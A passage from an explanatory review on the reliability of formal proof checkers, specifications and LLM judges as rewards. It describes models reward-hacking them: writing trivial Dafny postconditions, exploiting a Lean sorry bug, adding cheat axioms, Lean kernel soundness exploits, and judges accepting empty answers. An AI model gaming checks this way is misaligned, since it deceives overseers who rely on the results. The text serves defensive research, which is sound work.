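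Failing to find bugs is good evidence of their absence only if the search would probably have found them. Csmith, which generates random programs to test compilers, allows an unusually strong comparison. After about six CPU-years of testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues could find no wrong-code errors. In a separate experiment, they ran a million random programs through 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, and every version produced wrong code. That experiment took about a week and a half on 20 four-core machines, or roughly 2.3 CPU-years counting each core separately. The best version, LLVM 2.8, produced wrong code for only two of the million programs, but its developers had already fixed many bugs found by Csmith, while CompCert's middle end had needed no such repairs.

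The result applies only to programs that Csmith can generate. At the time, these had no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation.

Fonseca and colleagues could also compare verified systems with mature unverified ones, which have many known protocol bugs. But they studied only three verified systems, all of them research prototypes.

The lean-zip result is weaker evidence for the value of proof. The article reports no similar campaign against an unverified compression library. The round-trip theorem covers whether files decompress correctly, but the reported findings concern crashes and memory errors, which Lean's type system already helps to prevent. The campaign also lasted only nineteen hours. An attacker with the same equipment could run ten times as many executions in about eight days, although the rate at which a fuzzer finds new bugs falls steeply over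 time.

Long use puts a different kind of pressure on verified programs. The seL4 kernel's developers report no functional correctness defects in its verified code since 2009. The kernel has run in many situations that no tester would think to create, but it is hard to say how much effort attackers have spent on it.

*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that the verification effort found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, and credits the existing tests. For code this well tested, the main benefit of a proof is that it also covers untested inputs.

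All of these campaigns attacked programs whose authors wanted meaningful proofs. An optimizer rewarded for producing verified code might instead weaken the specification or assume what it should prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, an AI system with checks that reject weakened specifications, invented axioms and attempts to pass without a proof. It verified an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher without changing the executable code, but the proof covers only the portable version, not the versions that use a processor's vector instructions.

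## How often does a formal statement fail to say what was meant?

CryptoProver rejects attempts to weaken a specification, but that helps only if the original specification was right. Someone has to translate what the author wants into logic, and a proof checker can't compare the translation with the author's intent.

### Weak, vacuous and mistranslated statements

A weak statement omits part of what its author wanted. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, give the example of a function that returns the largest number in an array. An obvious postcondition (a condition on the output) is that the result is at least as large as every element. For the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, this accepts the right answer, 5, but also 100. To rule out 100, the specification must also require the result to be an element of the array. The omission also affects code that calls the function. A verifier checks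 that code using only the function's specification, so it can't prove that the returned number came from the array.

A statement is vacuous if its hypotheses contradict each other. No number is both below and above zero, so any claim about such a number is true, and a proof checker correctly accepts a proof of it. The contradiction can be hard to spot. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an olympiad problem about an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. An early version of the benchmark CombiBench expressed this as "no number below N is a period". But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean 0 is a period of every word. A model derived a contradiction from this and proved the theorem in a few lines, without doing any of the combinatorics. The hypothesis should have covered only numbers strictly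 between 0 and N.

A formal statement can differ in meaning from the original because Lean's arithmetic on natural numbers differs from ordinary arithmetic. Subtraction stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. One problem defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for days 1 to 6, and the task is to find the day when P is 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. But if t is a natural number, Lean evaluates t² − 12t as 0 on all six days, so P is always 180 and the theorem that P equals 160 exactly on day 2 is false. Division drops the remainder, which causes similar errors. The smallest n with 1/2 < n/9 should be 5, but Lean evaluates 1/2 as 0 and n/9 as 0 until n reaches 9, so the answer becomes 9.

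An optimizer can exploit a weak or vacuous statement, because a proof of it earns full marks without the intended work. If a mistranslation makes the statement false, a sound proof checker will reject every proof, so the optimizer gains nothing, but honest attempts also fail. The overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified likewise caused honest attempts to fail.

### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

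Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked five benchmarks for AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. With forks and revised versions, these came to 13 variants and 10,318 problems. The automatic checkers look for a risky pattern, then try to rule out the risk. For a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, for example, a checker tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses and reports a finding only if it can't.

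The audit produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings. The researchers labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 (76%) to be real, meaning that nothing in the problem ruled out the risk. In the other 13, the checker had missed a safeguard.

For 398 findings, the checkers supplied a machine-verifiable certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses conflict. Half of these, 199, are axioms in ProverBench's files. A prover may be able to cite an axiom instead of proving the fact it asserts, but the axiom's presence doesn't show that the theorem is false. The total also counts a problem again for each fork that contains it. FormalMath gives a cleaner figure, with 141 certified findings among 5,560 statements, or about one in 39.

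The true error rate is probably higher, because these checkers can't detect when a translator has left something out. In one textbook exercise, the student must prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312, so it can be proved by taking p = 1. An olympiad problem in miniF2F requires proving an inequality and determining when equality holds, but several versions include only the inequality. Some errors predate the translation. ProverBench took one problem from a source where two variables were swapped in the solution of an equation, and even a faithful formalization would have preserved the mistake.

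Language models can look for omissions, but the ones in the audit raised too many false alarms to be used alone. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, though only 30% of its alarms were correct. Newer models may do better.

Errors in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, had solved none of the originals but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Weakened statements can raise scores. When the researchers replaced those in ProofNet with the repaired ones from a later version, ProofNet#, scores fell. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are right.

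### When the model writes the specification

A model that writes its own specification can easily satisfy a verifier by writing a weak one. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They first rewarded a model for specifications that compiled and that Dafny could prove. The model learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove, and sometimes wrote postconditions such as "500 <= 5000", which are true of any program.

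The researchers then added a reward for strength, measured against a reference specification written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new specification earns this reward if Dafny can prove two implications:

- reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
- reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

A precondition is a condition on the input. The new specification must cover every input the reference covers and guarantee at least as much about the output. In the table, "strong" means a specification passed this comparison.

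| Training | Verified, 0.5B model | Strong, 0.5B model | Verified, 14B model | Strong, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reward for verification | 92.8% | 20.7% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Added reward for strength | 65.8% | 30.1% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the verification reward alone, the smallest model's verified share rose by 59 percentage points and its strong share by less than 3. Yan and colleagues say this is likely reward hacking, which seems right, since nearly all of the improvement was in the quantity they rewarded.

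But a specification can be weak without any gaming. Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures of a 3B model trained with the added reward for strength. In 60 cases the specification was too weak, in 51 Dafny couldn't verify it, and in only 4 was it trivial. Three of those 4 had the postcondition "true", and the other stated that a value equals itself. If the model had mainly been gaming the reward, it should have written many more trivial specifications, because they always verify. The 51 unverifiable ones are even harder to explain as gaming, since they stated more than Dafny could prove and lost the model reward. In one of them, the model correctly tried to specify that a function returns true exactly when all the numbers in a list are different, but it didn't produce a loop condition that would support the proof.

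Many of the weak specifications may also result from the difficulty of writing and proving strong ones. But this model's reward gave it a reason to avoid trivial specifications, so its failures don't show that models trained on verification alone failed for the same reason. Comparing rewards, as in the table, is a better way to identify the cause than examining any single weak specification.

### Programs that meet a weak specification

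In other work, the specification is fixed and the model writes the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) call this vericoding, and *A Benchmark for Vericoding* presents 12,504 specifications for it. Of the tasks in Dafny, 82% were solved by at least one of the nine models tested, compared with 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean. These were models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so current models would probably do much better.

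Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions from each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. The researchers kept such tasks. They argued that these are still valid vericoding tasks, "just different tasks than originally intended", and that a trivial program is a correct answer to a weak specification.

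This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure whether models can satisfy a given specification. It doesn't support the claim that the resulting software does what people wanted, because in about a quarter of the inspected successes the model had solved some other task. Specifications that allow this may be less common among all tasks, because the sample covers only successes and weak specifications are easier to satisfy. The researchers reported one set of 4,006 Lean tasks separately because its specifications were weaker. GPT-5 solved 38% of those and 18% of the other Lean tasks, although the two sets may differ in other ways.

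Bursuc and colleagues also gave the models plain-language descriptions of some tasks, but this didn't raise the success rate. That isn't very surprising, because the verifier checks only the formal specification, and a model gets no extra credit for using the description to work out what the author wanted.

### Certifying a specification as weak or strong

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) define weakness in a way that a machine can check. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input.

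To certify a specification as weak, their tool must find a second program that also satisfies it and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. It does this by making small changes to the original program, keeping the versions that Dafny still verifies, and running them on generated inputs. One benchmark program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny verified it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462 instead of 0.

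To certify a specification as strong, the tool writes a short program that calls the function twice with the same input, and asks Dafny to prove that the two outputs are equal. Dafny can't look inside the function during this proof and has to rely on its specification. If P(x) is the precondition and Q(x, y) the postcondition, Dafny has to prove that

P(x) and Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) ⇒ y₁ = y₂

for every x, y₁ and y₂. A contradictory precondition would make this true for no good reason, so the tool also tests whether Dafny can derive a contradiction. That test can miss some vacuous specifications, because Dafny may fail to find a contradiction that exists.

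Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 functions from two benchmarks whose creators had already labelled the specifications as weak or strong. The tool certified 91.3% automatically, and the researchers supplied certificates for the rest. They found that 3,323 specifications, or 85%, were weak. The certificates contradicted 16.3% of the existing labels. In the hand-labelled benchmark, 20 of 218 labels were wrong, and 19 of those errors were weak specifications labelled as strong. Human reviewers seem to have more trouble noticing what a specification permits than what it requires.

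For the sorting function, the invariant "the output is in order" is weak, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Also requiring the output to be a permutation of the input makes the specification strong, but a strong specification can still be wrong. If the author writes "largest to smallest" by mistake, the specification allows only one output, which is in the wrong order. Even the correct version leaves out running time, which isn't part of the output. A weak specification may also be what the author wants. For example, a route planner should be free to return any of several equally short routes.

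### Rewarding specifications that reject wrong outputs

SpecRL, the training method from Huang and colleagues, gives partial credit for strength. To build its tests, the researchers run a program on chosen inputs and have a language model replace the real outputs with plausible wrong ones. A candidate specification earns up to 0.2 for being readable and compiling, 0.3 for passing verification, and up to 0.5 for the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

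Suppose a specification for the function that finds the largest number is tested against four wrong outputs. Three are 14, 100 and 3 for the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and the fourth is 99 for an empty array, where the program returns −1. A specification that only requires the result for a non-empty array to be at least as large as every element rejects just the 3, so it earns a quarter of the credit for strength. Also requiring that result to be an element of the array raises this to three quarters. To earn the rest, the model has to specify the result for an empty array.

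Graded credit can keep a model improving after its specification matches the reference. For a function that searches a list for a name, one reference specification constrained the output only when the function reported a match, and it rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A model trained with a reward like Re:Form's wrote a specification that rejected 5. That specification was already stronger than the reference, so the model could get no further reward for improving it. The specification from the model trained with SpecRL rejected all 8.

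On a harder set of programs not used in training, a 7B model's specifications rejected 18.2% of wrong outputs before reinforcement learning, 17.6% after training with the Re:Form-style reward and 24.3% after SpecRL. Even with SpecRL's improvement, the specifications still accepted most wrong outputs. In a separate test that compared specifications with a reference, the share of strong specifications rose from 2.9% to 5.9%.

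A model can game either part of the reward when the other is missing. When Huang and colleagues removed the credit for rejecting wrong outputs from a smaller model's training, its specifications became weaker. When they removed the credit for verification, the model rejected more wrong outputs than ever, but fewer of its specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. The postcondition "false" is the extreme case, because it rejects every output, right or wrong. The full reward has to balance both parts, and Huang and colleagues also give zero to trivial specifications and to any answer that changes the program.

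The tests also take the program's behaviour as correct. If the program has a bug, the most accurate specification will describe the bug.

### Open problems with unintended answers

When intended solutions are rare, most of the solutions that pass can be unintended ones, as in the earlier calculation for very hard tasks. This can happen with open problems even if the prover doesn't search for loopholes, because a flaw in the wording of the statement may be enough to let an unintended proof pass.

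*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 test of Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems marked as open in Thomas Bloom's database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Experts could give a clear verdict on 200 of the answers that passed Aletheia's own checks. Of these, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős meant.

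Most of the other 50 answers relied on an unintended reading of a term or convention. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but Aletheia hadn't been given them, so many of these misreadings were avoidable. In other cases, the wording was wrong. Erdős himself had misstated one problem in a paper, and Bloom's database had copied it accurately. Experts had to compare each answer with the problem's history to find such errors, and Feng and colleagues planned to propose corrected wording.

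Translating the problems into Lean doesn't remove this work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that the AI system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended, and that nobody had noticed the error in the formal statement until the trivial proof appeared. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project in which an agent resolved nine formal statements from seven Erdős problems. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously solved. For another, the result depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under a second, and the conjecture is still open under a third.

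Adamczewski and Bloom tried to settle such questions in advance for their benchmark, which Epoch AI runs. Bloom chose the problems, and where the original was ambiguous, he picked the question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest one. An existing public library supplied 50 of the 68 Lean statements, and Bloom chose among its variants when there were several. The researchers generated the other 18 automatically, and Bloom checked each against the original. A model can prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. The proof checker requires the submitted theorem to match the approved statement exactly.

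With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored zero. The problems are among the hardest in the database, which probably explains most of the low scores. But the scores are also some evidence that the statements are sound, since these models would probably have found a short proof of any that were vacuous or trivially easy.

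## Can a proof checker be gamed?

An optimizer can get undeserved credit if the checking software accepts an invalid proof, even when the formal statement matches exactly what its author meant. Lean processes a submission in several stages, and some are much easier to exploit than others.

A Lean submission starts as source text containing the theorem and instructions for proving it, many of which are tactics, commands such as "simplify this" or "try induction". Elaboration turns the text into a proof term, which is a full derivation in Lean's underlying logic. The kernel checks that term against a fixed set of rules. The benchmark or training run wraps Lean in a program called a harness, which reads Lean's output and turns it into a verdict.

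Lean is designed so that only its kernel needs to be trusted. The elaborator is much larger, and users can extend it with metaprograms, which add notation and tactics. A bug in a tactic usually does no harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid term it produces. But a metaprogram can run any code while Lean elaborates the file, including code that writes to disk or passes definitions directly to the kernel.

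A fault in the harness or the elaborator can let a proof pass that the kernel never accepted, or that it accepted for a different statement. A fault in the kernel's logic, called a soundness bug, is worse because it lets someone prove a contradiction, and every other statement follows from that.

### Passing without a proof

Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof so that the rest of the file compiles. It normally prints a warning, which harnesses check for. In versions before 4.20.0, a tactic that searches the library for useful lemmas could leave such a gap without triggering the warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. One was for a miniF2F problem, and the other two, from the 7B version of the model, were for PutnamBench, which is based on a university mathematics competition.

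In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how much such proofs inflated the 7B model's score. They ran the model on 659 PutnamBench problems in Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug, and had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that compiled. An unfinished proof depends on a special axiom, `sorryAx`, even if no warning appears.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
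|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Direct sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With direct sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts raised the apparent total by five but the audited total by only one. This fits the prediction that exploits make up a large share of passes when honest solutions are scarce, since the model never solved more than 4% of the PutnamBench problems honestly. On miniF2F, where it solved at least three quarters of the problems, the audit found no exploits. The PutnamBench results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

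The audit found no such proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. Their developers had also trained them with feedback from Lean, so a prover trained this way doesn't always learn to exploit a hole in the checker.

The Meituan LongCat Team (2026) reports in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* that gaming became dominant during training, with the model's pass rate surging around step 80. The harness checked that each submission compiled and that the target theorem's wording was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. Provers need some of this freedom to add helper lemmas, but new definitions can change what a theorem's words mean, and a new axiom can assert what the model was supposed to prove.

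The team wrote a program that parses each submission and looks for cheating components, then resumed training from step 80 with this check in the reward. They tested the models from the original and repaired runs on 1,024 training problems. Each row of the table adds a check to those above it.

| Checks applied | Hacking model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Submission compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
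| Target theorem unchanged | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| No cheating components | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

About 71% of the hacking model's 999 passes under the original harness were cheats. It also produced far fewer valid proofs than the repaired model, which suggests that exploits had replaced real proofs. The share of exploits changed despite pass/fail scoring, probably because the model learned new tricks in training that worked on most problems.

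The repair didn't fully remove the habit. Of the repaired model's 702 outputs that passed the old checks, 203 (29%) failed the new one, even though such outputs no longer earned any reward. The new check also supplied the training reward, as the Qwen Team's monitor did, so these results can't reveal any trick that the check misses.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

Neither of those cases depended on a fault in the kernel, but in the summer of 2026 people using AI found several such faults. The first fix, released on 22 July in Lean 4.32.1, was for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to get a false proof accepted.

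The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, who had co-written a formally verified proof checker called Candle, published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean's kernel accepted. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean written in Rust, accepted it too.

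*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces the false proof to two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda. For some data types, Lean's kernel builds an auxiliary type and checks that instead, but part of the original type could be missing from the auxiliary type and go unchecked. nanoda did check that part, but it failed to verify a name inside a certain kind of expression. The false proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check. The nanoda bug was reported and fixed about a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

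Lean 4.33.0 came out on 10 August, and its release notes list five definite soundness bugs, including these two. Version 4.33.1 fixed three more on 21 August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

One of the three was in the Lean runtime, which also had the memory bug found in the lean-zip campaign. The runtime used a 32-bit counter to track references to each object, and pushing the counter past its limit could corrupt memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this corruption to construct a proof of falsehood.

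Another bug involved the kernel's equality test, which never accepts unequal expressions as equal but sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel stored its successful results in groups, so after confirming the first two equalities it would also confirm the third. That result was correct, but it meant the same test could give different results depending on what the kernel had checked before. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, a crafted input used this to get an inconsistent definition accepted and derive a contradiction.

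The third bug was in a test of whether an expression is a proposition. When the test was inconclusive, the kernel treated the result as "no" and skipped a safeguard. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well.

That makes eight soundness bugs fixed in about a month. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, the three August bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten people who check only their own work. This is much less reassuring for a training run, where the optimizer may find such inputs while searching for reward. Lean's guidance on validating proofs classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

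Other proof assistants have had the same problem. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz episode, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems. At one count, Agda's issue tracker had 83 reports of proofs of falsehood, 9 of them still open.

### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's formal proof is 13 million lines of Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents one that fits in a screenshot, which shows Lean's editor marking it as checked.

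The fault was outside the kernel. Lean can save time by compiling a computation to machine code, running it and accepting the result as an axiom. For extreme inputs to one string-slicing function, the logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Combining the two results gave a proof that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem follows from that contradiction.

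The kernel followed its rules, but it had been given a false axiom. The problem is visible in Lean's list of the axioms the theorem uses, which includes an extra one for the compiled computation. Lean once used a single general axiom for all compiled results, but it now creates a separate named axiom for each, according to its notes on native computation. A harness that permits only the three standard axioms would reject this proof of Fermat's theorem, but it would not have caught the Collatz bug this way, because a kernel bug can produce a contradiction without any extra axiom.

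### Comparator and independent checkers

Comparator is the tool that Lean recommends for proofs that may be malicious. Someone first writes a trusted file containing the statement to be proved. Comparator then:

1. Runs the untrusted solution in a sandbox, which restricts what its code can reach.
2. Exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data with no executable code.
3. Compares the exported theorem with the trusted statement and checks its axioms against a permitted list.
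4. Has the kernel check the exported proof again.

According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, users can also have it run nanoda. The Lean Eval benchmark counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution.

Comparator should stop many of the tricks that work on a harness like LongCat's, because it checks the final theorem and its axioms instead of searching the source for known cheats. Such a search is harder to make complete in Lean, where a submission can define its own notation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues doubt that Comparator would have caught the bug that DeepSeek's model exploited. But Vamshi and Yang exposed the proofs that used the bug by listing their axioms, so a strict axiom check would probably catch at least the cases they found.

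Comparator can't make up for an error in the kernel. At least two of the five soundness bugs listed for version 4.33.0, including the Collatz bug, could let a false proof pass Comparator when it used only the official kernel.

With a second checker, an attacker has to get the same proof past both programs. nanoda rejected both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the equality bug, and the counter bug didn't affect it because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. If each program missed one attack in a thousand independently, both would miss only one in a million, but their failures aren't always independent. nanoda shared the bug about propositions, for example. The attack in the Collatz proof combined two different bugs.

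Another checker, lean4lean, also had the Collatz bug, because its code for these data types copied the official kernel's design. The Lean developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the bug about propositions. Lean (2026) lists another checker, nanobruijn, and invites anyone to submit more. A checker adds the most protection if its developers work from a description of the logic instead of copying existing code.

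The developers of lean4lean also hope to prove it correct. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that it can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, while running 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. He had proved parts of the checker correct. The Collatz bug involved nested data types, which are among the last parts still to be formalised, so the proof did not yet cover it. Even a complete proof will depend on an accurate formal description of Lean's logic, and Lean itself will have to check the proof.

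### A bet on expert scrutiny

In September 2026, two formal-verification specialists bet $256 on whether a false proof would fool experts for two days. The bet resolves "yes" if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and appears to establish a significant result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof, and finding the flaw must take at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the formal statement.

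The researcher who bet "yes" has a background in formal methods and security. He expects AI companies to train heavily on theorem proving because Lean can score proofs automatically. Reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. He also thinks security engineers should expect to be surprised. The Rowhammer attack, for example, exploits the physics of memory chips, which a model of the software leaves out.

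His opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs and cheating. But he thinks experts can expose a fake because it must look normal however they inspect it. The malformed definition in the Collatz proof passed the kernel, but Lean's elaborator rejects it when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. Experts could automate this test for every definition in a proof. They can also study the exported data in a fresh copy of Lean without running the attacker's code.

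They disagree mainly about whether such tests can keep up with the size of AI-written proofs. The opponent thinks people can audit a small proof well but worries about an exploit hidden in a very large one. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof, an honest one, is already far longer than anyone could read in 48 hours. He also says he gave little attention to mistakes in the formal statement, which the bet counts too. Experts missed the error in the statement of Erdős problem 124 until an AI system trivially proved the flawed statement, so a mistake of this kind may be the easiest way for him to lose.

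People who reviewed the Collatz proof recognized it as a cheat, and so did Claude, so it is a poor precedent for answering "yes". The bet is also weak evidence about training. A run can grade millions of answers, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, and no expert will spend even a minute on most of them, so a false proof only has to pass the automated checks to earn a reward.

### How quickly faults close

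Lean's developers repair reported faults quickly. They pushed a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small example and reported it. For the string-slicing fault, they merged a fix for the memory problem in about three hours and corrected the mismatch between the code and the definition five days after the report.

Finding the faults took much longer. Trail of Bits says the string-slicing fault affected every stable version of Lean 4 up to 4.33.1. The first stable version came out in September 2023, so the fault had been there for about three years. An optimizer that found it in that time could have used it until someone noticed the false proofs. Stronger AI models have probably shortened such delays, but the recent run of discoveries also suggests that more bugs remain.

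Once repaired, a fault in a proof checker usually stays fixed, because the same kernel returns the same result on the same proof. Developers can keep the exploit as a test for every later version. The Lean Kernel Arena runs a shared set of such tests on independent checkers, and its maintainers ask for more false proofs that checkers should reject. In Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, a file defines the natural numbers with a wrong computation rule. A poorly written checker might compare that rule with itself, find a match and accept a contradiction. After a repair, anyone can also recheck old proofs to find which ones depended on the fault.

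A first repair can be incomplete. When the developers fixed the test for propositions, the old version remained in another file, and they had to fix it there too. In version 4.34.0 they added checks that go beyond the known exploits. For example, the kernel now checks the computation rules it generates for new data types, so a future bug in generating them is less likely to lead to a contradiction.

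A fix also protects only people who install it. Version 4.20.0 fixed the bug that let DeepSeek's model skip proofs, but Vamshi and Yang's 2026 experiments and the LongCat team's proof server both ran version 4.15.

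## How do natural-language rubrics fail?

A rubric describes, in ordinary language, a target that nobody can write as a theorem for Lean to check, such as "a helpful answer to a medical question." A language model called the judge decides whether an answer meets the target.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used this method to train models on medical and science questions. For each question, a language model turned a reference answer into 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers report using rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify, and GLM-5's developers define criteria such as creativity and coherence for chat data.

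The judge marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or unmet (g = 0). Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it shouldn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as

R = [sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of all |w|

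which always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the question is how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 |
| Says to see a doctor if the burn is large | 3 |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −2 |

If a rubric for burn advice gives 5 points for saying to cool the burn with water, 3 for mentioning a doctor, and 2 for not recommending butter, an answer that only says to cool the burn scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Adding a sentence about seeing a doctor raises this to 1. Adding six paragraphs of padding, or a false claim about antibiotics, leaves it at 1 because of a specification gap, since the rubric mentions neither. A blank answer should score 0.2 for not recommending butter, but it scores 0.7 if the judge makes a checker error and credits it with the advice about water.

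### Judges that accept empty answers

A judge can make errors as crude as crediting a blank answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy had started giving answers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them. It made these errors even though it had no rubric to interpret and only had to compare each answer with a reference answer.

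The researchers then tried ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. Claude accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

Retraining the judge worked well. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled as wrong answers, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7B judge accepted the empty responses 0.1% of the time. Asking a judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was much less reliable, and raised Qwen2.5-7B's error rate on grade-school mathematics from 12.8% to 87.6%.

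Some newer judges are much harder to fool this way. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer and found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially one. They also asked which of a judge's faults a policy will exploit. A fault can affect training only if the policy happens to produce an answer that triggers it, so they multiplied three quantities:

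exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that the policy writes 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept the second when it appears. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs.

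Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO, the training algorithm, scores each answer relative to a group of eight answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that answer scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the group average. If it accepts six, each scores only about 0.5 above. Because few answers to hard problems are accepted, an accepted exploit there changes the policy more.

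Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only after they fine-tuned the model to produce the patterns. The starting model produced one of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and three runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A short run can therefore miss a serious fault in a judge. Blocking known exploits one by one is a poor fix. When the researchers automatically rejected one pattern, the policy exploited another in all four runs.

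### Answers that praise themselves

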